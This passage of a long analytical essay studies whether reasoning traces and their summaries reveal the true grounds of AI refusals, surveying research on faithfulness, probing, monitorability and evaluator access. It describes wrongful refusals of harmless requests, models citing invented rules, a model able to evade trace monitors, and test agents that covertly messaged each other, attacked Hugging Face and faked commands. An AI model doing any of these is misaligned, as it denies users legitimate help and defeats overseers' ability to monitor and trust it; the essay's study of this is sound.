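1. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
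2. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

The same formula gives the chance that a rare error appears at least once in n pairs. If the error rate is 0.06%, a figure taken from the o1 test only as an example of a low rate, that chance is 1 − 0.9994ⁿ.

| Pairs reviewed | Upper bound if none mismatch | Chance of seeing a 0.06% error at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 16% |
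| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 95% |

One person could review 300 pairs in a week or two. Finding no mismatches would be good news, but a service that refused a million requests a month could still be misreporting its reasons for up to about 10,000 of those refusals.

If summaries often omit the ground for refusal, a much smaller audit would reveal it. If summarizers dropped the deciding clause as often as the open-weight models' answers dropped the hint, five pairs would have about a 98% chance of including at least one omission. If the omission rate is moderate, a few hundred pairs give a usable estimate. For example, six mismatches in 300 pairs would put the rate at 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

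These figures assume that the reviewer notices every mismatch. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 limits the true rate to about 2% instead of 1%. Tired readers miss things, so an audit of 5,000 pairs would probably need a model to do the first reading, as GPT-4o did in OpenAI's search for deception. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of the sound pairs would produce about 50 false alarms, alongside perhaps three real errors if the true rate were 0.06%. A person could check all of those in a day.

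A more serious weakness of a plain random sample is that most refusals may be of plainly harmful requests, where the reason is obvious and a summarizer is unlikely to get it wrong. If only 5% of refusals were mistaken, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them. Even if all 15 summaries matched their traces, the reviewer could conclude only that the mismatch rate for mistaken refusals was below about 18%. The audit could therefore have excellent results but reveal very little about users like the leaflet writer. The reviewer should take a separate sample of refusals that users disputed, or send the model harmless requests that sound dangerous and audit the ones it declines.

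The definition of a mismatch also needs to be strict. A lenient reviewer could accept "safety guidelines" as a fair description of the rule against toxic gas and pass the leaflet summary. Before the audit starts, the developer and the reviewer should agree that a summary fails if it omits the fact that decided the refusal.

Even with full access, a reviewer auditing past refusals could not examine every trace, because OpenAI discards the reasoning of customers who have a no-storage agreement. Results can also go out of date quickly. Amazon Web Services, which resells Claude, warns in *Extended thinking* that the prompt given to the summarizer for Claude 4 models is subject to change. A new prompt could alter what the summarizer leaves out even if the answering model stayed the same, and the reviewer would have to draw a new sample.

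Even a large, current audit would judge a summary's accuracy by comparing it with the trace. If the model refused the leaflet writer for a reason it never wrote down, the summary could match the trace in every detail and still give her the wrong reason.

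## Whether the trace contains the ground of the refusal

In the leaflet example, the trace contains a missing purpose as the ground of the refusal. The model may have refused because it believed the purpose was missing, or it may have been about to refuse anyway and added that reason to fit. Whether the trace is faithful depends on which of these happened, and part of the answer lies in how models learn to write about rules.

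### How traces come to cite rules

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, explained how OpenAI taught its o-series models to reason about its safety rules. The method has six steps:

1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained only to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It collects requests, each with a label for a safety category such as self-harm or illicit behaviour, and puts the rules for that category into the prompt. The detailed rules for one category run to between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens.
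3. The prompt tells the model to analyse the request under those rules and cite the relevant passages ("OpenAI policy section X says that ..."). The model must then decide whether to refuse, and leave the analysis out of its answer.
4. Another reasoning model, the judge, scores each result several times. OpenAI uses the lowest score, because any single reading may miss a problem, and keeps only the examples that score well.
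5. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the starting model on the requests, traces and answers that remain. The model learns to recall rules it can no longer see.
6. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further requests, and the judge's scores become part of its reward. OpenAI added this reward for o1 and o3-mini.

The judge sees different things at different stages:

| Stage | What the judge sees |
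|---|---|
| Writing the examples | Nothing; it has no part yet |
| Filtering | The request, the trace, the answer and the rules |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing; the model imitates the examples that passed |
| Reinforcement learning | The request, the answer and the rules, but not the trace |

OpenAI points out in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), its shorter account of the work, that earlier methods used the rules only to label good and bad answers. The model never saw the text of the rules, so it could learn to refuse without learning a rule it could cite.

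In one published example, a user asked o1 how to make a convincing copy of a disabled parking permit. In its trace, the model identified the request as forgery and wrote that the policy required a refusal. Its answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that."

The answer was this bare because OpenAI's style rules for outright refusals allowed only a short apology and a short statement of inability. In OpenAI's tests, o1 followed this style in 79% of such refusals. OpenAI was therefore training these models to state the ground for a refusal in the trace and leave it out of the answer, so users who could read only the answer were not told why they were refused. The move to safe completion in 2025 relaxed this style, but the models' habit of citing rules in the trace comes from the same training.

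### Training traces without grading them

In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that it could not train policy compliance onto the trace. Three months later, Guan and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning directly optimises the trace on examples that OpenAI selected partly for how well they discussed policy.

The two statements are easiest to reconcile if the earlier one referred to rewards and penalties. OpenAI worried that a model that loses reward for an incriminating thought might learn to hide it, as its experiment on penalised traces later showed. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write text like the examples, but it doesn't reduce the model's reward for anything it writes in a later trace. The model receives rewards during reinforcement learning, where OpenAI hides the trace from the judge to avoid encouraging deceptive traces.

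Taken literally, the 2024 statement was too broad. The judge rates the trace's quality when it filters the examples, so awkward traces may drop out of the set the model imitates. Rewarding the answers also shapes the traces indirectly, because a model may come to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in answers the judge rates poorly. OpenAI acknowledged that indirect pressure in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A defensible version of the statement would be that OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the model for what it writes in the trace.

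Even that version only deals with concealment. Even if training never penalizes its traces, a model that has learned by imitation to cite a rule before refusing may cite one whether or not the rule affected the decision.

### Whether the cited rule exists

Once OpenAI has removed the rules from the prompt, the model quotes them from memory. In another published trace, o1 considered whether it could translate a sentence with forbidden sexual content. It quoted several sentences as OpenAI's policy and concluded, correctly, that translation was allowed. Guan and colleagues print excerpts from the content rules only for illicit behaviour and self-harm, so a reader can't use their paper to check whether the quoted sentences are in the actual policy.

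They measured how often traces referred to the right part of the policy, using a variant of o1-mini with a reduced training setup. They picked out sentences that mentioned a policy, a guideline or what was "allowed", and had another model match each one to a safety category. When a request called for an outright refusal, the trace referred to the right category 75% of the time, compared with 27% for a model without the safety training. In the other 25% of cases, the trace cited the wrong category or none, so even a perfect summary of it could not have given the right one.

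The 75% figure also comes from a lenient test, which counted a trace containing only "illegal content is not allowed, so I will refuse" as a reference to the policy on illicit content. The test could not detect an invented rule if it was on the right subject. Invented rules do occur in traces, such as o1-preview's reasoning that writing a study plan would be "doping".

Auditors can also check by asking the model to state its rules in advance. For *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), researchers asked models for "concrete, testable criteria" for refusing in each of 45 categories of harm, and had them declare whether the phrasing of a request would change their response. An auditor can compare such declarations with what the model does. But a model could follow its declared rule perfectly and still have a rule that its developer never wrote.

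A real rule can also lead a model to the wrong decision. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, gave open-weight models a long set of safety rules and told them to cite the relevant ones before answering. All three models became less helpful on harmless requests. One refused request was "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?", where the word "eliminate" may have triggered the refusal. On harmful requests, the rules helped one model but made the other two, both Llama models, more vulnerable to two kinds of attack. Under one of these attacks, the smaller Llama model complied with 78% of harmful requests with the rules, compared with 44% without them.

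Jin and colleagues got better results from a few simple rules with worked cases. They suspect that long lists of rules make a model look for matching words instead of judging the request. If so, a rule cited in a trace may be the actual ground of the refusal, though the model applied it badly. The leaflet refusal could have happened this way, since a question about mixing chemicals resembles the rule against toxic gas whatever the question's purpose. The models in the study were small and lacked OpenAI's training, so the result is at most weak evidence about the hosted models.

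### The hint experiments

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from multiple-choice tests. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then look in the trace for any statement that the hint influenced the answer.

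Anthropic ran the best-known version of the hint test in 2025, with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace was not a sign of fuller disclosure. Both models are now old, and two models are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning models in general.

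Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions from two public examinations. He collected 41,832 responses, of which 10,276 showed the influence of a hint. The rate at which models admitted using the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

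The rates also depend on the classification method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints that reported the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a range from 40% to 90% is too wide for the choice of method to explain.

He found a larger gap between traces and answers. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models left more than half of the hints they had admitted in the trace out of the answer. On this evidence, the trace records what influenced a model imperfectly, but much better than the answer does.

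### From hints to refusals

These experiments show that a trace can omit something that changed the output, but not how often traces omit the ground of a refusal. There are reasons to expect that rate to differ from the rate of omission in the experiments.

Traces may well mention a safety rule more readily than a stray remark by the user. A model that is supposed to work out an answer has some reason to leave out that it copied one from a hint, whereas models trained like o1 have learned to bring up rules. The kind of influence seems to matter a great deal. In an experiment Young describes with 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

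Refusals can also depend on influences that no rule covers, such as the wording of the request or the impression a user makes. The closest influences tested were hints that report the user's opinion, which models mentioned using only 53.9% of the time. If a model refused because a question resembled others it had learned to refuse, its trace might never mention that.

More importantly, the hint tests look for one type of error, a real influence that is missing from the trace. The opposite error, a reason that appears in the trace but had no influence, matters at least as much to a refused user. The leaflet writer would waste her time correcting the belief about her purpose if the model was going to refuse her anyway. To find this second type of error, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the refusal changes too.

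### Whether changing the trace changes the refusal

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open-weight models on 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They generated five traces for each request and five answers for each trace, then scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

If a model always refuses after one trace and always complies after another, its scores for the request will vary widely overall but not at all after a given trace. If the trace made no difference, the scores would vary as much after a single trace as they did overall. Fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with deliberative alignment, the average standard deviation after a fixed trace was 0.003, so the trace almost entirely determined whether the model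 refused.

This is good evidence that the decision isn't always complete before the trace begins, but weaker evidence that the reasons in the trace matter. That is because a typical gpt-oss trace ends with "Must refuse", and an answer that follows those words will be a refusal no matter how poor the argument before them was.

So the researchers also stopped the traces after each sentence and let the model continue from there. They used 32 requests on which different traces led to different outcomes. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was settled gradually. In a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, the first sentence often settled it.

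One of the requests was for instructions on identity theft. The small model complied in almost all of 15 attempts when its trace opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", and refused every time when the trace opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". Neither opening gives a reason to comply or refuse. A faithful explanation of the refusal would have to mention that the trace happened to begin in the third person, which no summarizer would include and no user could contest.

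Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that models trained by imitation may learn to produce reasoning that looks like deliberation but only partly functions as it. The two models also differ in size, so training may not fully explain the difference between them. The 32 requests were specially selected, and most refusals are less finely balanced.

### Whether the decision comes before the trace

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for the decision to refuse or comply inside the model before it had reasoned in text. They gave four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b, several thousand harmful and harmless requests and recorded each model's internal state at the first token of the trace. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from that state whether the model would eventually refuse.

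Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95. Another probe, given only the first word of the trace, did little better than guessing, so the information was in the model's internal state and not in what it had written. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the request's end.

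Being able to predict a refusal doesn't show that the model has already decided to refuse, though. Anyone who reads a request for bomb-making instructions can predict a refusal, and the model may still need to reason before it refuses. Ri and colleagues accept that an early signal isn't a fault in itself when a request is clear-cut. Their stronger evidence comes from interrupting the trace.

They cut each trace after its first 20%, generated eight answers from that point, and calculated

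variation = 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of those answers that were refusals. The result is 1 when refusals and compliances are equally common and 0 when every answer goes the same way. The average was already below 0.2 in every model. A value of 0.19 corresponds to a split of 95 to 5, so after the first fifth of the trace the outcome had usually stopped moving.

In the test most directly relevant to the leaflet refusal, the researchers looked for swings, places where the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Only 15% to 34% of traces had one. For each swing, they generated 100 answers from the trace up to that point and 100 from the trace with the swing included, then compared the refusal rates. Depending on the model, between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of answers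 were already going the same way.

The leaflet trace contains such a swing. The model writes that safety information would be fine for a protective purpose, but that it should decline because the user hasn't stated one. If it behaved like these four models, the clause about the purpose probably had no effect. A test with 100 answers on each side can miss a small effect, but a small effect would not make the clause the ground of the refusal.

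Some swings did matter, and 87% to 98% of those pushed the outcome in the direction of the text. So these models do genuinely deliberate about refusals, but not often. Several training methods were meant to make models reason more about safety, including one built on traces that discuss policy. Most shifted the balance between refusing too much and refusing too little, and none consistently increased the number of swings that mattered.

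These findings are mostly compatible with the evidence that the trace changes the refusal. An outcome that settles within the first fifth of a trace still depends on that fifth. Yamaguchi and colleagues also selected requests on which the model wavered, while Ri and colleagues used a broad mixture. When Ri and colleagues switched reasoning off, 70% to 97% of requests kept the same majority outcome, so the trace made a difference for up to 30%. Wrongful refusals of borderline requests may be over-represented in that group, though neither study tested this directly.

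To find out whether an internal state causes a decision, researchers have to alter that state. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for a model's decision whether to call a tool. In some cases they could read the decision before the model had produced any reasoning tokens. Pushing the internal state in the opposite direction changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the trace often justified the new one. The study did not test refusals, but if they work the same way, a trace can contain a fluent argument for a refusal that something else caused.

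*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of a medical model, translated the model's internal states into words while it was still reading each request. Signs of a safety concern appeared for 11 of 14 requests that the model went on to refuse, for the six harmful requests that it answered, and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of a refusal mostly appeared only once the model began to write. At least in this model, recognising danger was therefore separate from deciding to refuse, and an early signal may reflect only the recognition.

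### Testing one clause

A developer could apply the same method to a single disputed refusal. In the leaflet case, it would cut the trace just before "but the user hasn't stated one" and let the model finish 100 times, then do the same from just after that clause. Suppose, for example, that the model refused 30 times from the earlier point and 98 times from the later one. The clause would then be a good candidate for the ground of the refusal. If the model refused 96 times from the earlier point, the cause would lie in the opening of the trace or in the request itself.

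The developer could also replace the clause with a true statement of her purpose and see whether the refusals stopped. This version needs more care because the model would be continuing from a sentence it might never have written. Both tests are easy enough to run for an individual complaint. The test for an omission from a summary checks whether the refusal makes sense without the clause, while these tests go further and check whether the refusal would still have happened.

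### Monitorability since 2025

Developers have mostly studied a different property of traces, monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from them. A trace can be useful for this without fully explaining the behaviour, just as a burglar's diary can help the police if it gives the date of the burglary but not the motive.

OpenAI reported in December 2025 on 13 evaluations of monitorability. In one group, which comes close to the question about refusals, the researchers change something in the model's situation and a monitor has to find out from the trace why the behaviour changed. OpenAI judged most leading models to be fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Reading the trace worked much better than reading only actions and answers in almost every setting, and longer traces worked better than shorter ones. Two large reinforcement learning runs had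 not noticeably harmed monitorability. One test of whether the model was trying to please the user gave very low scores, which fits the poor results for hints about the user's opinion.

The researchers also asked the models follow-up questions, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer. Monitors learned more from the new trace a model wrote while considering the question than from its reply. OpenAI writes that the models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user", and a user who asks why a request was refused gets only the reply.

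*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (OpenAI, March 2026) tested whether models could disguise their traces if they tried. Researchers gave 13 models instructions for writing the trace, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower case. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often noted in the trace that they were failing, but continued to fail. Control fell when a model reasoned for longer, and rose slightly when the researchers told it that someone was monitoring.

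These results were also mildly good news for refused users, because a model that can't keep a given word out of its trace is unlikely to be shaping the trace for its readers. But OpenAI admits that following an instruction about lower-case letters is only a proxy for deliberate concealment. A trace can also be wrong without the model trying to control it, for example by leaving out the cause of a refusal.

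### Traces that OpenAI graded by accident

Deliberative alignment depends on hiding the trace from the judge during reinforcement learning. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that this separation had failed in some runs, where graders took the traces into account. The failure affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its policy of avoiding grading based on traces.

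In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer from the AI safety organization Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. That concern was about dangerous models, not unexplained refusals.

For refusals, much would depend on what the graders rewarded. If they rewarded traces that discussed policy in an orderly way, training could have strengthened the model's habit of citing rules without giving those rules any more influence over its decisions. A monitor designed to detect cheating would probably not detect this change.

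### GPT-6 Astra

The trend reversed with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the monitor could read everything.

Astra also appears to have more control over its trace. Forkast, a trade publication, put controllability at 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure is near the top of the range in the March study, and Astra's is far above it. The test conditions may differ, but only a very large difference could explain a jump of that size.

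In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI concluded that Astra-class models could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which it told the model to do so. It found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

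Astra could therefore be both better behaved and harder to explain. Better control is a particular problem for refusals because the instructions may come from a deployer. If a business had told the models of early 2026 never to mention a confidential restriction, even in their reasoning, they would usually have mentioned it anyway. A model with Astra's degree of control might comply, and then neither the trace nor the answer would contain the ground of the refusal. This is an inference from the figures, as the published tests did not involve refusals.

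### Reasoning outside text

Press reports at the time of the release described a possible technical cause of Astra's less legible traces. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built Astra with looped Transformers. A Transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes data through a stack of layers to produce each token. A looped Transformer passes the data through the same layers several times before producing a token, so it can do more computation per token. This extra computation does not appear in the trace. Forkast calls the technique recurrent depth and links it to the less legible traces.

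The safety experts who spoke to Fortune were more cautious about that link and did not necessarily think the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. They feared that other companies would copy it and take it further, until models reasoned in steps that no person could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that described trace monitoring as valuable but fragile.

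All language models do some of their computation outside the text they generate. OpenAI warned in 2025 that larger models might do more of their reasoning internally and less in the trace. It found that a smaller model given longer to reason could sometimes match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but would use more compute, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". A developer that wanted better explanations of refusals could make the same tradeoff, though it would need the extra compute for every request.

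Refusals are likely to be among the first decisions to disappear from the trace. Many need little reasoning, and OpenAI locates the risk of evasion in such cases. In the open-weight models, the outcome was often predictable before the first word. A model that could do more reasoning internally would have even less need to write about an easy refusal. It would still produce some text to summarize, but if the trace read only "disallowed, must refuse", even an accurate summary would be useless.

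Current methods for reading a model's internal states would not supply the missing reason. A probe can estimate how likely a refusal is, but it does not explain the refusal. The medical study put internal states into words and found a safety concern, but that concern was equally present when the model went on to help. If the leaflet writer learned that the model's internal states included a concern about chemicals, she still would not know why it refused her and answered somebody else.

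Someone could still resubmit the leaflet question with and without the stated purpose, because that test doesn't require a trace. If the purpose made a difference, they could write to her that the model normally answers people who say why they are asking, but had failed to take account of what she wrote. That explanation could be true and useful, but it would be a report of an experiment, and somebody would have to decide that her complaint was worth running one.

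## Who can read the trace

Anyone investigating the leaflet writer's complaint would want to read the original trace, but very few people can. The writer can't, and the deployer usually has only an encrypted copy. The developer can decrypt it, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders work inside the company. Regulators' powers may also extend to traces. But these readers have their own purposes, and someone looking for sabotage may have neither a reason nor permission to read a school's question about cleaning products.

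### The user and the deployer

The user sees the answer and whatever summary the deployer displays. The deployer can only send the encrypted trace back for a model to read, and Anthropic restricts even that. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read traces from Claude Fable 5.1. If the school's software switched from Fable to Opus after the refusal, Opus would have to explain the decision without the reasoning behind it. For its newest models, Anthropic also checks that the earlier conversation hasn't changed. A programmer who corrected the school's instructions and sent them back with the old trace could get an error.

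Between tool uses, some Claude models write short progress notes for the person watching. A deployer can show these notes while keeping the reasoning hidden, but the person sees only a summary of each note. A model that refuses without using a tool writes no such notes.

A deployer that runs gpt-oss can compare the raw trace with the summary for every refusal, because OpenAI extended its response format so that one response can contain both. The deployer has to save the traces itself, though, because OpenAI's formatting rules remove earlier reasoning from the conversation once the model gives its final answer.

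If the school ran gpt-oss and had kept the trace, its programmer could find the clause about the missing purpose in under a minute. The programmer could then add an instruction to look for a stated purpose, run the request again and send the leaflet writer the result. OpenAI's advice against showing traces to end users wouldn't prevent this, since the school could tell her the reason without showing her the text. But an operator may not want to give the reason if its own instructions caused the refusal. She would then be complaining about the operator, and the only person who could read the trace would work for it.

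### The developer's monitors and staff

OpenAI gave monitoring as one reason for hiding traces, so it always intended to be able to read them itself. Its researchers can read raw traces from training and testing. Whether anyone can read a customer's trace depends partly on the customer's contract.

OpenAI keeps no prompts, responses or traces from business customers with a zero data retention agreement. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI may keep for staff to review.

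Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, an addition to these arrangements. OpenAI's existing safeguards for these customers check each request separately, while the new system looks for patterns across related requests. The data stays on machines the customer controls or, in a planned version, on OpenAI's machines under the customer's encryption keys. If the system detects a possible risk, OpenAI receives a signal identifying the type of activity. Staff can use the signal to decide whether to act against the customer, but they can't read the conversation.

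Similarly, Anthropic lets customers keep the records it uses to detect misuse in their cloud storage, under their own keys, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Eight members of a financial-sector group, whose roster includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, helped define the requirements. The requirements covered what automated review may see and when, if ever, a person may look at the records.

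These systems protect customers from curious employees, but they also prevent a helpful employee from looking into a refusal unless the customer supplies the material. The automated part is unlikely to help, because it searches for misuse by customers, not for models refusing harmless questions. It might even mistakenly flag a question about mixing chemicals. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

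OpenAI has an appeals process in which a customer can investigate an alert or enforcement decision in its own records and choose to share what is relevant. The process concerns action against the customer, so it doesn't obviously cover a single refusal, but it could serve as a model for reopening one. In the leaflet case, the customer would be the school. It could send OpenAI the conversation and the encrypted copy of the trace, which may be the only one left if the school has a no-storage agreement. OpenAI's servers can decrypt such copies to continue a conversation, but letting an employee read one would require a new procedure, and OpenAI would need to still have the key.

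OpenAI offers zero data retention only to eligible API customers. Someone who uses ChatGPT directly has no such agreement, so OpenAI may still have her conversation when she complains, though having it doesn't oblige anyone to read it.

### What evaluators had seen before the summer of 2026

Developers had already let a few outside organisations read material that the public couldn't see. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared an unredacted copy, along with unredacted samples of data from its earlier alignment tests, which look for behaviour the developer didn't intend.

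METR got wider access for a 2026 report on the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside an AI company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its public report, but they had no editorial control over the rest.

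Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in July 2026. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists the subjects as strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, read its safety monitors' traces to help testers find weaknesses. Those monitors are models that check for misuse, so their traces could contain the reason for a refusal that the answering model had no part in.

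None of this work was about wrongful refusals, but evaluators who can run a model and read its traces could study one without the customer's records. They could repeat the leaflet writer's request and count how often the model overlooked her purpose, which would be good evidence about what happened in her case.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case of outsiders reading traces after something went wrong comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them used it this way, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

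OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

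The traces allowed the investigators to work out why the agents had attacked. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, and they mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked. They expected it to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI hadn't set up that check. As in the leaflet case, the trace contained a mistaken belief that explained the behaviour and would have been hard for an outsider to infer from the result. Someone who saw only the actions might have guessed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks.

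Reading the traces was difficult even for experts. The investigators took the word "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the three investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. In one case it missed a large amount of data, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt describing the output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

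One of these faults matters for summaries too. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A summarizer with the same fault would repeat the refusing model's claim that the leaflet writer had given no purpose, even if it also had her message.

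The investigators also had to ask whether the records were genuine. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained tests in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents were much less inclined to falsify their traces. Wijk and colleagues weren't sure why, but suggested it might be connected with OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on traces.

### The terms of that inquiry

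OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR had wanted such inquiries to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposed examining whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

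OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the traces. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty for intellectual property reasons, and the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

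Some readers thought the terms were much too restrictive. One, commenting on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested that legislation might have to require this after serious incidents.

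Reviewing a refusal would differ from the inquiry, which examined what hundreds of agents had done together. No one was waiting for the inquiry to change a decision. An investigator whose account The Code archived thought they had reached "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of the reasoning on some important topics, but that is of little use to someone who wants to know about one sentence in one trace.

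Reviewing a refusal should also be far easier. The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, although part of that went on analysing the message board. They couldn't rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The leaflet writer's trace is only five sentences long, and the developer could rerun the model that wrote it as often as needed, but she has nobody with permission to look at the trace.

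### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given METR such access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

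Press reports differ on whether that access could include a customer's trace. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data among the things still off limits, which would mean METR couldn't open the leaflet writer's trace. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions customer data only as something Anthropic may redact from METR's publications. In that case, METR could perhaps open the trace but might not be able to publish what it read. Both outlets carried Reuters reports, and NDTV's is more specific about access.

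METR can publish without Anthropic's approval and can publicly dispute the redactions. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in September, was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic will pay for that work and already has a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

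OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Their access varies considerably:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Raw traces from a handful of models; transcripts from training and tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour | Four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
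| METR | Transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
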